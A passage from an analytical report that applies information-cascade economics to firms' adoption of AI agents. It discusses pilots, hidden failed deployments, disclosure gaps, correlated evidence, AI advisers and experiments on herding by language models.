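If a pilot costs £15,000, the first shop should run one. If it then adopts the agent, the second and every later shop should copy it without running their own. Every later deployment then depends on one pilot of 100 tasks with no failures. If the agent is bad, all the shops adopt it 37% of the time, compared with about 5% if pilots were free. They do turn down fewer good agents, about 10% instead of 20%, because an unlucky failure is less likely with fewer pilots.

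The second shop's choice not to run a pilot is sensible for the shop but wasteful for the group, a problem economists call free-riding. If it ran a pilot, each later shop could infer the result from its decision and would gain the same £11,500. With a hundred shops to come, a £15,000 pilot would produce more than £1.1 million of benefit, but the shop that paid for it would receive only £11,500.

Bikhchandani and colleagues show that in the simple model, where one good and one bad pilot result cancel exactly, the second firm will not pay any price for a pilot, because no result could make it strictly better off than copying the first firm. When evidence costs money, the group can stay wrong even if overwhelming private evidence is available, because firms that could find it stop looking. Even a small charge for asking an earlier firm about its reasons is enough to let wrong cascades survive.

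Copying can also leave firms less accurate than if they had never seen each other's decisions. Suppose the first firm's pilot is right 70% of the time, and news of its decision reaches others correctly 95% of the time. A firm that follows the news will be right 68% of the time, compared with 70% if it ran its own pilot. If a right decision gains £100,000 and a wrong one loses £100,000, that difference is worth £4,000, so the firm will still copy if a pilot costs more than that.

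Real firms have reasons to test that these models leave out. A shop can also use a pilot to learn where to set the refund cap and which claims to keep away from the agent, but it can't learn these things from a rival's adoption. A private test is more useful the more an agent's performance depends on the firm's own software and customers. Firms that test little may not be free-riding. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed blamed a shortage of suitable test data, customers with unusual requirements, and slow feedback. An insurer, for instance, may learn of an agent's mistake only when it loses money or a patient's approval is late. The theory gives good reason to expect too little testing, but the surveys don't establish how much of the shortfall comes from watching rivals.

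### Waiting for someone else to move

A firm can also run its pilot and then wait to see what its rivals do. A shop with one clean pilot expects to gain £42,400 by adopting now. If it could first see whether a rival adopted after its own pilot, it would expect to gain £53,900, so it should wait if the delay costs less than £11,500. But if every shop waits, they learn nothing from each other.

In Chamley and Gale's 1994 model of this problem, as Bikhchandani and colleagues describe it, more firms have the chance to invest when conditions are good, so the number that do invest is informative. Each firm chooses at random whether to invest or wait. In a small version with the same pilots, ten shops have each tested an agent, and each can adopt now or pay £5,000 to wait a month and see who adopted. In equilibrium, a shop with a clean pilot adopts immediately only about 25% of the time. If the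 agent is good, about nine shops have clean pilots. On average, two of them adopt in the first month and the other seven follow in the second. If no shop adopts in the first month, they all give up, and this happens about 8% of the time when the agent is good. If the agent is bad, at least one shop adopts in the first month 61% of the time, and any others that had clean pilots then follow.

In Zhang's 1997 model, all the firms wait for the best-informed one to adopt and then copy it. The better a firm's evidence, the less time it is prepared to wait, so as time passes with no adoption, firms learn that nobody has very precise evidence. A firm might even choose to learn less, because its rivals may move sooner if they can't expect it to go first.

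Adoption figures for AI in general faintly resemble this pattern. The Census Bureau's figure for US businesses was fairly flat until early May 2026 and then picked up, but a rise of a few percentage points over five months is much slower than the instant rush in Zhang's model. For agents, there are only scattered surveys, too few to show when a pause or a surge occurred.

A surge in adoption could happen without firms copying each other. On the tasks that Li and colleagues built, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 32% of the time and its successor Opus 5 more than twice as often. If many firms were waiting for an agent that could do most of a job, they might all adopt one soon after such a release, each relying on its own tests. Price cuts, annual budgets, or a software supplier adding agents to a product its customers already use could have the same effect.

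The timing of pilots would help to separate these explanations for a rush to deploy agents. If firms were waiting for each other, the rush should follow a visible decision by a firm that others think is well informed, and the followers should deploy without new tests or despite bad results. If a better model caused the rush, it should follow the model's release, firms should run new pilots before deploying, and even firms that had seen no rival adopt should join.

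## Why failed deployments stay out of sight

When an agent is unreliable, many firms that test it get bad results, and many that deploy it find out within weeks. Other firms could learn from this, but much of this information never reaches them. This can happen because firms with bad results adopt the agent anyway, or because outsiders don't notice when firms decline the agent or stop using it.

### Bad results that change nothing

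In the basic model, a pilot is right 70% of the time. Suppose an agent is unreliable but the first two firms both get good results by chance. If the next twenty firms still run pilots, about fourteen will get bad results, but all twenty will adopt. Even though nobody conceals anything, an outsider with a complete record of decisions would see 22 adoptions and none of the evidence against the agent.

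Under one-sided observation, firms see who adopted an agent but not who tested it and declined, or who quietly stopped using it. If a shop tries a refund agent for a month and goes back to its old process, its competitors won't notice. A public list of every firm that had tested the agent, with its decision, would solve this problem, but it wouldn't help in a cascade, where firms would have to publish the actual pilot results.

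Deployment gives much stronger evidence of an agent's reliability than a pilot does. An agent that fails on average once in 100 tasks will often get through a 100-task pilot without a failure, but in a shop that handles 100 refund claims a day, it will fail about 30 times in the first month. Shops that adopted the agent in a cascade would soon learn how unreliable it is, provided they noticed the failures. But if they then stop using it for refunds without announcing the change, the number of known adopters doesn't fall, and later shops keep copying them.

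### When only adoptions are visible

Guarino, Harmgart and Huck (2011), in *Aggregate information cascades*, analyse a group of firms that decide in random order whether to adopt. Each firm knows how many others have adopted so far, but not how many have declined or what its own place in the order is. In equilibrium, cascades can form only on adoption, the visible choice. Firms may reach a point where they adopt whatever their pilots show, but never one where they all reject regardless of their pilots.

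Suppose there are ten shops, and one with a good pilot sees no adopters. It may be early in the order, or earlier shops may have had bad results. If the agent is reliable, some shop soon adopts it, so on average only about 1.4 of the ten shops find no adopters when their turn comes. If the agent is unreliable, about 3.2 do. Finding no adopters is therefore about 2.27 times as likely with an unreliable agent. But a good pilot is 2.33 times as likely with a reliable one, which slightly outweighs the lack of adopters, so the shop's belief that the agent is reliable is 50.7%. With more shops, the ratio for finding no adopters rises from 2.27 towards 2.33 but never exceeds it.

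In *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck calculate the odds for each number of visible adopters and compare the theory with the choices of 195 people in a laboratory. The table gives results for groups of ten, with the odds converted to probabilities.

| Adopters visible | Belief after a bad pilot | Participants who adopted | Belief after a good pilot | Participants who adopted |
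|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 15% | 50.7% | 46% |
| 2 | 23% | 18% | 62% | 60% |
| 3 | 34% | 33% | 74% | 78% |
| 4 | 61% | 53% | 89% | 89% |
| 9 | 93% | 88% | 99% | 97% |

A cascade begins once four shops have adopted, because even a shop whose own pilot went badly should then adopt. Belief in the agent jumps at four because the count can stay at three while several shops decline, but once it reaches four the next shop always adopts. Belief keeps rising with the count after that, although later adoptions add no evidence. A shop that sees nine adopters can infer that it is last and that nobody declined, so the first four must all have had good pilots.

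Shops wait for four adopters, rather than the two early ones that are enough in the basic model, but this extra caution only partly makes up for the hidden rejections. An unreliable agent has a 27% chance of starting a cascade of adoption before the tenth shop decides, compared with about 15% if rejections are visible. A reliable agent has a 97% chance of starting one. Hiding rejections therefore makes mistaken adoption more common and mistaken rejection less common, even among shops that reason perfectly.

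The result changes if firms can judge how many others have had a chance to decide. *Biased social learning* (Herrera and Hörner, 2013) assumes that firms arrive at random but at a known average rate, and that everyone sees when each adoption happens. A long period without an adoption then suggests that firms have tested the agent and rejected it. Suppose that one shop a month, on average, tests the agent and decides, with the same 70% pilots and an even prior. After about nine weeks without any adoption, even a good pilot no longer justifies adopting, so no shop ever does. This happens to 23% of reliable agents. Herrera and Hörner also prove that if there is no limit to how strong a pilot's evidence can be, firms eventually learn whether the agent is reliable, even though rejections are hidden.

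Outsiders rarely know how many firms have tested a particular AI agent, or when. This is closer to what Guarino and colleagues assume, so one-sided observation probably tilts firms towards adoption. But if a vendor has advertised an agent heavily for a year, a firm might reasonably assume that most of its large rivals have tried it, and wonder why none has said so.

In laboratory groups of ten, more than half of the participants with a good signal declined when they saw no adopters. Overall they adopted no more than 40% of the time, while the theory predicts almost 60%. With a belief of 50.7%, they lost almost nothing by declining, so this is weak evidence of bad reasoning. But it does suggest that people can be too suspicious of an option that nobody seems to have taken. Firms considering AI agents, however, can usually find plenty of adopters.

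### Three adopters out of how many?

The earlier example of a 100-task pilot shows how much can depend on firms that nobody sees. A good agent gets through that pilot without a failure about 90% of the time, and a bad one about 37%. Suppose a shop sees three rivals using the agent, each of which adopted it after its own clean pilot. If those three were the only firms that tested it, a bad agent would produce this result about 5% of the time, and the odds that the agent is good would be 15 to 1, as before.

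Suppose that ten firms tested the agent independently and only the adopters are visible. If the agent is bad, three or more firms will still adopt it about 77% of the time, so seeing three adopters is no reassurance. If exactly three of the ten adopted, the odds are more than 30,000 to 1 that the agent is bad, because a good one would have given about nine of them a clean pilot. At least seven of the ten would have to adopt before the agent was more likely to be good than bad.

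A shop usually won't know whether three firms tested the agent or ten. If it thinks these are equally likely, three visible adopters favour the agent being good by only 2.5 to 1, about as much as a single clean pilot. A shop that forgets about the firms that may have tested the agent and not adopted it will be far too confident, even if every adopter tested honestly and reported its results accurately.

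Vendors' case studies have the same weakness. If fifty shops run the pilot with a bad agent, about eighteen will have no failures, so the vendor can easily find three satisfied customers for its website. It could do the same with a good agent, so the case studies are almost no help in telling a good agent from a bad one. They may still help readers learn what the agent can do or how to connect it to a payment system.

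### Learning from other firms' successes

Participants in one set of experiments made this mistake even though they knew which results were missing. In *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024), they chose whether to spend €1 on a project that paid €3.40 if it succeeded. A project succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22, and each participant saw only one of the dice. Investing was worthwhile only if that die showed a 9 or 10. Participants could also see the results of earlier projects, but only those that someone else had invested in.

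Suppose the other investors each see a different die and invest when it shows a 6 or higher. A project whose visible die shows a 6 has a 15% chance of success. Among the projects on record, however, 30% of those with a 6 succeeded, because another investor had already screened them using a different die. The break-even rate is 29%, so a participant who trusts the record will invest. Barron and colleagues explained all of this to participants, who still relied heavily on the record and invested too often.

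When the researchers replaced one person in each group of three with a computer that could see all three dice, the record of past projects looked even better, and the remaining participants became more overoptimistic. The bias disappeared when everyone in a group saw the same die. If the same holds for AI agents, well-informed firms could mislead others by choosing well. A retailer that deploys agents only for the claims they handle best will have an impressive record, and firms with messier claims may copy it. Firms can more safely learn from others that would judge an agent by the same criteria.

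People overlook failed deployments partly because missing evidence doesn't come to mind. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers. A computer showed them mostly the numbers that agreed with their first guess, and many averaged only the numbers they saw. A short on-screen reminder to think about the other numbers reduced this error by about half. A manager can create a similar reminder by asking a vendor how many customers tried the agent and left.

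The problem is much older than AI. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argues that managers learn from a biased sample, because failed companies disappear and the business press concentrates on successful ones. He calls this the undersampling of failure, and shows that it makes risky practices look better than they are. Suppose a cautious way of deploying agents always gains a firm £20,000, while a bold one gains £100,000 half the time and loses £100,000 the other half. The bold approach gains nothing on average, but if people see only the firms that made money, it appears to gain five times as much as the cautious one.

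Krakovsky (2004) reports that Denrell had the idea at a seminar where the speaker described serial entrepreneurs as persistent and good at winning support for projects that others doubted. Denrell thought that people would also need these qualities "in order to fail spectacularly". An account of a successful agent project may likewise credit a determined executive who overruled the doubters, but a reader who doesn't know about the failed projects can't tell whether determined executives help.

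### What companies disclose

The best evidence on what developers publish about their agents is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a search for public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. The search found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Nine agents had published capability scores, but only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to the model underneath. Of the 240 entries on safety and evaluation, 135 were empty. The empty share was 66% for agents sold to businesses for automating office work and 44% for chat products. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had found the same imbalance a year earlier, with plenty of information on what agents could do and little on safety.

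An entry may be empty because the developer ran no test, kept the results private, or published them somewhere the researchers missed. Staufer and colleagues gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. In at least one case, an outside company did run a test. PacketLabs tested HubSpot's Breeze agents for security weaknesses, but HubSpot published neither the methods nor the results.

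The firms that use agents may have little to publish. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no fixed set of test tasks, so they had no failure rate from one to report or conceal.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents in which AI caused harm with the public filings that the US-listed companies involved made to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. The companies themselves reported 1.7% of the incidents. Another 1% or so led a company to add details of the technology, product or harm involved to an existing warning. Half were of a kind that the company's filings never mentioned, before or after the incident.

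These gaps don't show that companies broke the law. US rules require a company to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and one failure at a company the size of Alphabet may not qualify. Disclosure has also improved. Among incidents involving errors, breakdowns and attacks on AI systems, the share whose type the filings never mentioned fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26.

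But this improvement consists mostly of general warnings. A filing counts as covering an incident if it mentions the right kind of risk, even in a sentence about AI in general. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised. Competitors already know that agents can fail, and they can't learn from such a warning how often this happens. Most firms considering an agent would want to hear from other deployers, but companies that had only deployed a system, without providing it, had warned of the relevant risk beforehand in just 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that had only provided one.

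There is little evidence that companies stay quiet about failed deployments because they fear lawsuits or investors' reactions, though this is plausible. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) names organisational hesitancy and a lack of incentives as barriers to reporting, but doesn't measure either. Liability can also give a company a reason to disclose, because a filing that presents a risk as hypothetical after it has happened can mislead investors. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and others, which found that share prices react less to an incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. That gives companies a reason to issue broad warnings, but it doesn't show that worry about share prices keeps them quiet about particular failures.

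Documenting suppression requires evidence that a firm had a bad result and that the firm or its vendor acted to keep it from others. Confidentiality terms are one way to keep results from others. Some software licences, such as Oracle's database licence, forbid customers to publish performance tests without the vendor's consent. There seems to be no count of how many contracts for AI agents contain such terms, or how often they have stopped a customer from reporting a failure. The evidence so far establishes that little information comes out, but much less about the reasons.

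### What incident databases miss

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, two public databases of AI failures, rely largely on news reports. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that developers and deployers can keep much fuller records of their own incidents, but outsiders cannot study these records unless companies share them. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

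*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to enter a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record that survives, and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the incident must fit its definitions. If each filter let through half the incidents that reached it, fewer than 2% would pass all six.

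A refund agent that refuses one valid claim in fifty would probably fail at the second filter. The customer sees a polite refusal and has no reason to suspect that an AI system was involved or that other customers had the same experience. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American teenager passes the filter easily. Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to over-represent sudden, dramatic harms reported in English and to miss slow or scattered ones. Ordinary unreliability, which matters most to a firm choosing an agent, is usually slow and scattered.

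Coverage also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which uses incident counts to estimate risks for insurers, notes that reports increase when AI attracts public attention, even if failures do not. As AI becomes routine, each failure may attract less coverage. According to the paper, this growing underreporting is probably much the larger effect. If so, a fall in reported incidents per user would be poor evidence that agents have become safer.

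### Failures that do become public

Some failures do become public, often against the company's wishes. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) draws on 9,705 news articles about AI incidents from three databases, with at most one article per incident from each. Journalists have reason to cover these incidents because a failure at a famous company attracts readers. Security researchers build reputations by finding flaws, and in 2025 they showed that hidden text on a web page could hijack Perplexity's browser agent, Comet. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents they studied. If a popular agent often caused spectacular damage, other firms would probably hear about it.

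Publicity can also make a good agent look bad. Suppose a good agent fails one task in 1,000 and a bad agent fails one in 100. If 1,000 shops each give the good agent 100 tasks, and ten shops each give the bad agent 100 tasks, the good agent will fail about 100 times and the bad one about 10 times. If journalists report one failure in ten, readers will see ten stories about the good agent and one about the bad. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend estimating how much people use a system separately from how much harm it does, though for most kinds of AI the figures on use are not public.

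Some companies also describe their failures voluntarily, as Kyndryl and Salesforce did when they told Lazzaro that they had deployed agents too widely at first. Their accounts are useful to other firms because they show that having many agents can be a sign of poor focus. But Lazzaro chose the companies from those that ranked highest for their use of agents in a *Fortune* survey, so a company that had tried agents and given up would not have been included. Kyndryl and Salesforce could present their false starts as lessons because they had gone on to do better.

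## When firms rely on the same evidence

A firm that could see every adoption, rejection and failure would still need to know how much separate evidence lay behind them. Suppose a benchmark ranks a refund agent highly, and such rankings are right 70% of the time. If a hundred shops adopt the agent because of the ranking, without running pilots, their adoptions amount to one piece of evidence, and an outsider should be 70% confident that the agent is reliable. An outsider who mistook the adoptions for the results of separate, equally accurate pilots would be 98.6% confident after only five. The same mistake is possible if the shops all read one analyst's report or asked the same AI model the same question.

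Firms' evidence often overlaps only in part. Suppose a hundred firms each estimate an agent's failure rate with equally large errors, and the correlation between any two firms' errors is 0.2, perhaps because they took some test cases from the same public set. The average of n such estimates is as precise as the average of n/(1 + 0.2(n−1)) independent ones. A hundred firms' estimates are therefore equivalent to about 4.8 independent estimates, and adding more firms cannot raise that number above five.

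Consulting several AI models has the same limitation. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates fourteen advisers that are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all fourteen are wrong on about one question in 20 million. This rises to about one in 2,000 if their errors have an underlying correlation of 0.2, and about one in 70 if the correlation is 0.5.

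### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect is economists' term for treating overlapping evidence as independent. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked people to estimate an unknown number from one computer's signal and three reports, each of which averaged that signal with a new one. Similarly, a shop might read a benchmark that puts an agent's failure rate at 1%, along with three consultants' reports that each average the benchmark with the consultant's own test. If each consultant's test found 5%, each report gives 3%. The shop would get 2.5% by averaging the four published figures, but the four underlying tests average 4%.

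Enke and Zimmermann found that the median participant went 68% of the way from the correct answer to the naive one. In this example, that would mean an estimate of about 3%. With higher stakes, the figure was still 65%. The median participant made no such error in a simpler version of the task, so people can correct for overlap when it is easy to see. Firms have a harder job than the participants, who knew how the reports were made.

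In a cascade, correlation neglect can lead even a well-informed firm to ignore its own evidence. Suppose five shops have adopted an agent, the first two after good pilots and the other three by copying. A sixth shop runs a more thorough pilot, with a precision of 0.9, and the result is bad. Its belief that the agent is reliable should fall to 38%, so it should reject the agent. If it counts all five adoptions as good pilots, it will be 88% confident that the agent is reliable and will adopt it.

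Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Bohren in which some firms always decide alone, and the information from their decisions should eventually correct any mistake. But the other firms can grow more and more certain of the wrong answer if they badly underestimate how much copying goes on, and they never settle on an answer if they badly overestimate it.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, show that a worker who ignores the overlap between their own evidence and an AI's can become less accurate as the AI improves. Trusting the AI too little may partly make up for this.

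### An influential first customer

A single firm with slightly better evidence can also leave the group relying on one signal. In the earlier example, a first firm with a precision of 0.72 instead of 0.7 cut the group's accuracy from 84.5% to 72%. Most of that loss comes from the better-informed firm deciding first. If it decides second, the group is right about 82% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that some modern courts do much the same.

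Vendors of AI agents have every reason to want their most famous customer to adopt first. If a large bank announces that it has deployed an agent, smaller firms may reasonably assume that it ran better tests than they could. But having them all copy the bank helps the group only if the bank's decision is right more than 84.5% of the time, the accuracy of two pilots that agree. The bank's work may also differ from theirs. If its decision is right for a smaller firm only 65% of the time, that firm should give more weight to its own pilot.

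A consultancy can have the same influence less visibly. If it recommends an agent to fifty clients based on one evaluation, other firms see fifty adoptions, perhaps in several industries, and may never learn that all fifty had the same adviser. This is an inference from the theory, since nobody seems to have measured how often a famous customer or a consultancy prompts other firms to adopt AI agents.

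### When a little public information does harm

Public evidence that arrives before anyone decides can have the same effect as an influential first customer. Suppose a public leaderboard, which ranks agents by test scores, has a precision of 0.72, while pilots still have 0.7. Every firm, including the first, should then follow the leaderboard whatever its own pilot shows. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for a similar case, in which people judge news stories one after another and all see the same AI prediction. Applied to the leaderboard, the formulas give these results.

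| Precision of the leaderboard | Do pilots affect any decisions? | Chance that the group settles on the right choice |
|---|---|---|
| No leaderboard | Yes, at first | 84.5% |
| 0.60 | Yes, at first | 78.0% |
| 0.69 | Yes, at first | 80.4% |
| 0.72 | No | 72.0% |
| 0.80 | No | 80.0% |
| 0.90 | No | 90.0% |

Even the weakest leaderboard does harm here, because it breaks ties. If the leaderboard favours the agent, a single adoption is enough to start a cascade. This part of the loss depends on assuming that a firm with balanced evidence follows its own pilot. If such firms choose at random instead, the group is right only about 75% of the time without a leaderboard, and only leaderboards with a precision between 0.7 and about 0.75 do harm. Sufficiently precise public evidence helps under either assumption, which is relevant to proposals to publish test results.

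Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a model by Le, Subramanian and Berry in which more accurate customer reviews can also make a wrong cascade more likely, because an early favourable review of one product can stop buyers from trying a better one.

Published scores often predict poorly how an agent will perform in a particular firm, so many firms should give a leaderboard less weight than a good pilot. But a firm that has not run a pilot has no results of its own to weigh against the leaderboard.

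### AI advice that nobody can see

A firm can look up the leaderboard its rivals use, but it usually can't tell whether they asked an AI model for advice. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) models this situation. Firms decide in turn, and everyone sees the decisions but not which firms used AI. On average, a share λ of firms use AI, and they all receive the same recommendation, which has precision q_A. Each of the others runs an independent pilot with precision q_I.

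Wang identifies two opposing effects. Firms that follow the same recommendation produce long runs of identical decisions, which other firms may then join (echo-herding). But firms that reason well know that a run may reflect a single recommendation, so they discount it and may rely on their own pilots for longer (echo-discount).

When the AI is less precise than a pilot, AI users start to follow the crowd before other firms do, and the recommendation never becomes public. If more than half of firms use AI, wrong cascades are more common than without it. If only a few do, wrong cascades are rarer if firms toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, but more common if they follow their own signal.

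When the AI is more precise than a pilot, a firm without AI copies even a single earlier decision, because that decision may have come from an AI user. An AI user, however, will go against any number of identical earlier decisions if the AI recommends otherwise, and this reveals the recommendation to everyone.

Suppose the first firm adopts an agent and an AI user later rejects it. Everyone can infer that the recommendation was negative and that the first firm acted on a good pilot. If the AI's precision is 0.84 and a pilot's is 0.7, the odds are 2.25 to 1 against the agent. One more good pilot, which multiplies the odds in the agent's favour by 2.33, would just justify adopting, so later pilots still matter. If the AI's precision is 0.85, the odds are 2.43 to 1 against. No single pilot can overcome that, so every later firm rejects the agent.

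So a small improvement in the AI can keep pilots from correcting its mistakes. In Wang's example, where a tenth of firms use AI, the chance of a wrong cascade jumps from 11.7% to 15.5% as the AI's precision passes 0.845. The precision must reach about 0.883 before the chance falls back to 11.7%. A smaller jump, of 2.9 percentage points, occurs at a precision of about 0.73. Above 0.845, the group is wrong exactly as often as the AI, and the share of firms using it affects only how soon its recommendation becomes known.

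Wang assumes that firms reason perfectly and know how common AI use is. Real people may give AI advice much less weight. Lu, Wang and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which groups of eleven people judged news stories in turn. The AI was right 75% of the time and unaided participants about 52% of the time, so perfectly rational participants would always have followed the AI. The average participant gave the AI's prediction about half as much weight as their own impression, but 3.5 times as much as one earlier participant's judgement. A minority relied on the AI enough to follow it whatever their own impression was.

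### Language models as traders

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeats a 2009 herding experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, using language models in place of the original 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Eight traders act in turn, and each sees the earlier trades, the current price and a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Each trader says what it would do with a good signal and with a bad one, which shows whether the signal affects its decision. Hansen and Lee, both economists at the US Federal Reserve, used four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro) and averaged the results.

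They call a decision rational if the trader would buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one, although following the signal isn't always the most profitable choice.

| How the price responds to trades | Rational decisions, professionals | Rational decisions, models | Same trade whatever the signal, professionals | Same trade whatever the signal, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 46% | 61% | 19% | 9% |
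| Only slightly | 51% | 97% | 12% | 0% |
| Not at all | Not tested | Over 99% | Not tested | 0% |

(The professionals also refused to trade, whatever their signal, in another 12% to 17% of decisions.)

If the price responds fully, it already reflects what earlier trades revealed, and traders do best to follow their own signals. In the few cases where the models ignored theirs, they traded against the crowd. If the price never moves, the game is the basic cascade model, and a trader should join the crowd once the numbers of purchases and sales differ by two. The models could have done so in 38% of their decisions but never did. Their explanations suggest that they failed to learn from others. In nearly two-thirds of them, the models worked out the asset's value from their own signal alone.

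The models did herd when Hansen and Lee told them when herding was profitable. With these instructions and a fixed price, they took most of their opportunities to herd, though they sometimes also herded when they shouldn't have. When the researchers changed the colours of the signals so that red stood for good news and green for bad, Llama 3 sometimes followed the crowd, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded against its signal every time. Changing the payoffs, running longer sessions, and telling the models to act like humans driven partly by greed and fear each made little difference.

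A more recent experiment found much more herding. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had thirteen models recommend songs based on their titles and lyrics. When the models could see how many earlier recommendations each song had, their choices moved further from their independent judgements, on average, than people's had in a similar study. People's choices moved back towards their independent tastes over time in 15 of 16 groups, but the models' did so much less consistently. More capable models herded less. The comparison with people is rough, because the people in the earlier study listened to different songs and chose which to download.

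The precision of the private signals may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models private signals that balanced the choices of others. The models followed their own signal 61% of the time when signals were 70% precise, as in the Federal Reserve experiments, but only 40% when signals were 55% precise. The experimental setting also affects herding. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) finds that advanced models often recognise a classic herding experiment, and that they herd less when they have to infer others' views from a conversation.

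### From trading to buying software

In most share markets, buying pushes up the price, which makes it less profitable to copy earlier buyers. The subscription price of an AI agent doesn't normally rise as more firms buy it. The fixed-price version is therefore the closest to a firm's decision, but Hansen and Lee have no results from professionals for that version. A vendor may even set its price to encourage a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Welch in which, if buyers' private evidence is weak, a seller that must keep to one price earns most by setting it just low enough for everyone to buy, whatever their evidence.

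Trading experiments can show how people or models combine a private signal with others' choices, but not whether a firm would pay for a pilot, because every trader gets a free signal of known precision. Language models also can't simply stand in for managers. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), none of the language models tested reproduced all the human results of an experiment in which shoppers could infer a product's quality from the waiting time caused by earlier purchases.

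Even a model that never herds when trading can cause herding among the people it advises. If a hundred shops ask it whether to adopt the same refund agent, and its answers are based only on the published evidence, most of them will probably get the same answer. Hansen and Lee chose not to study the effects of many investors relying on the same model.

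## Other reasons firms adopt together, and how to tell them apart

Besides learning from each other or relying on the same evidence, firms may adopt together because the agents have improved, because rivals with agents are taking their customers, or because their managers worry about how refusing to adopt would look. Adoption figures look much the same in all these cases.

### Agents that become good enough

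The simplest explanation is that agents now work well enough for many firms to want them. Suppose each shop requires a minimum success rate before it will use an agent, and these minimums are spread evenly between 40% and 90%. If the success rate rose from 32% to 66.5%, as it did from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 in the tests described earlier, adoption would rise from zero to about 53%, even if every shop tested the new model independently.

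Economists call an event that reaches many firms at once a common shock, but firms may respond to it at different times. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT, finds that firms with access to the same system differ in whether and when they adopt it. The earliest adopters among US public companies were larger, more highly valued and more dependent on intangible assets. Large firms might therefore adopt a new model months before small ones do, and an observer could easily mistake the small firms for followers.

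Firms may also adopt AI together because they made the same earlier decision, which prepared them for it. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) estimates that remote work made firms more likely to recruit people with generative AI skills, and finds the same effect when comparing occupations within a firm. Two consultancies that had gone remote might both adopt AI early without either knowing what the other was doing.

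Models have clearly improved, which must explain some of the adoption. Improvement is a less convincing explanation for firms that test little, since they probably learned of it from vendors, the press or each other.

### Rivals who gain an edge

Under payoff complementarity, adoption by other firms changes what adoption is worth to a firm. A shop that would gain £100,000 from a reliable agent and lose £100,000 from an unreliable one would, on its own, adopt only if it were at least 50% confident that the agent was reliable. If its rivals use agents to offer instant refunds, and it will lose £60,000 of business unless it deploys one too, adopting is the better choice at any confidence above 20%. A shop that is only 30% confident after a bad pilot will then adopt, even though its rivals' adoption hasn't changed its opinion of the agent, because it expects to lose £40,000 by adopting and would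 lose £60,000 by holding out.

Network effects, which economists such as Katz and Shapiro have studied since the 1980s, are another source of complementarity. As more firms use an agent, more software suppliers connect their products to it and more job applicants know how to run it. *Informational Cascades in IT Adoption*, an article for technology managers, argues that network effects do not cause cascades directly but make them more likely and much harder to stop. A late adopter gains from joining the majority even if the early adopters chose badly.

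Competition can also make a firm less likely to adopt after its rivals have. The first shop with instant refunds may win customers, while the tenth merely matches the other nine. Suppose that two rivals' adoptions have cut a third shop's gain from a reliable agent to £40,000, while an unreliable one would still cost it £100,000. The third shop now needs to be at least about 71% confident that the agent is reliable. In the basic model, a third shop with a bad pilot is only 70% confident, so it would reject the agent and the cascade would not start. The article's example is the telecoms companies that ignored this effect and built far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s.

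The British businesses that feared falling behind without AI may have had good reason. That depends on how easily their customers could switch to a competitor, which will differ greatly between an online shop and a mine.

### Managers who protect their reputations

The person who decides to deploy an agent is often an employee with a career to consider. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers may ignore their own information and copy each other's investments because they care about their standing in the job market. Able managers tend to see the same evidence, so they also tend to make the same mistakes. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sums up the motive as "share the blame".

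Suppose half of all managers are able and run pilots that are right 90% of the time, while the others' pilots are no better than coin tosses. The average precision is still 70%, and nobody knows who is able, including the managers themselves. In the extreme case, able managers always get the same result. Two managers each decide whether to deploy the same agent, observers assume that each acted on their own pilot's result, and everyone later learns whether the agent was reliable.

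| The manager's decision | Chance the manager is able, if the other agreed | Chance the manager is able, if the other disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 66% | 60% |
| Wrong | 33% | 7% |

A manager looks better for making the same decision as the other manager, whether that decision turns out right or wrong, and the benefit is larger when it is wrong. A manager whose pilot went badly therefore has a reason to adopt if the other manager has adopted.

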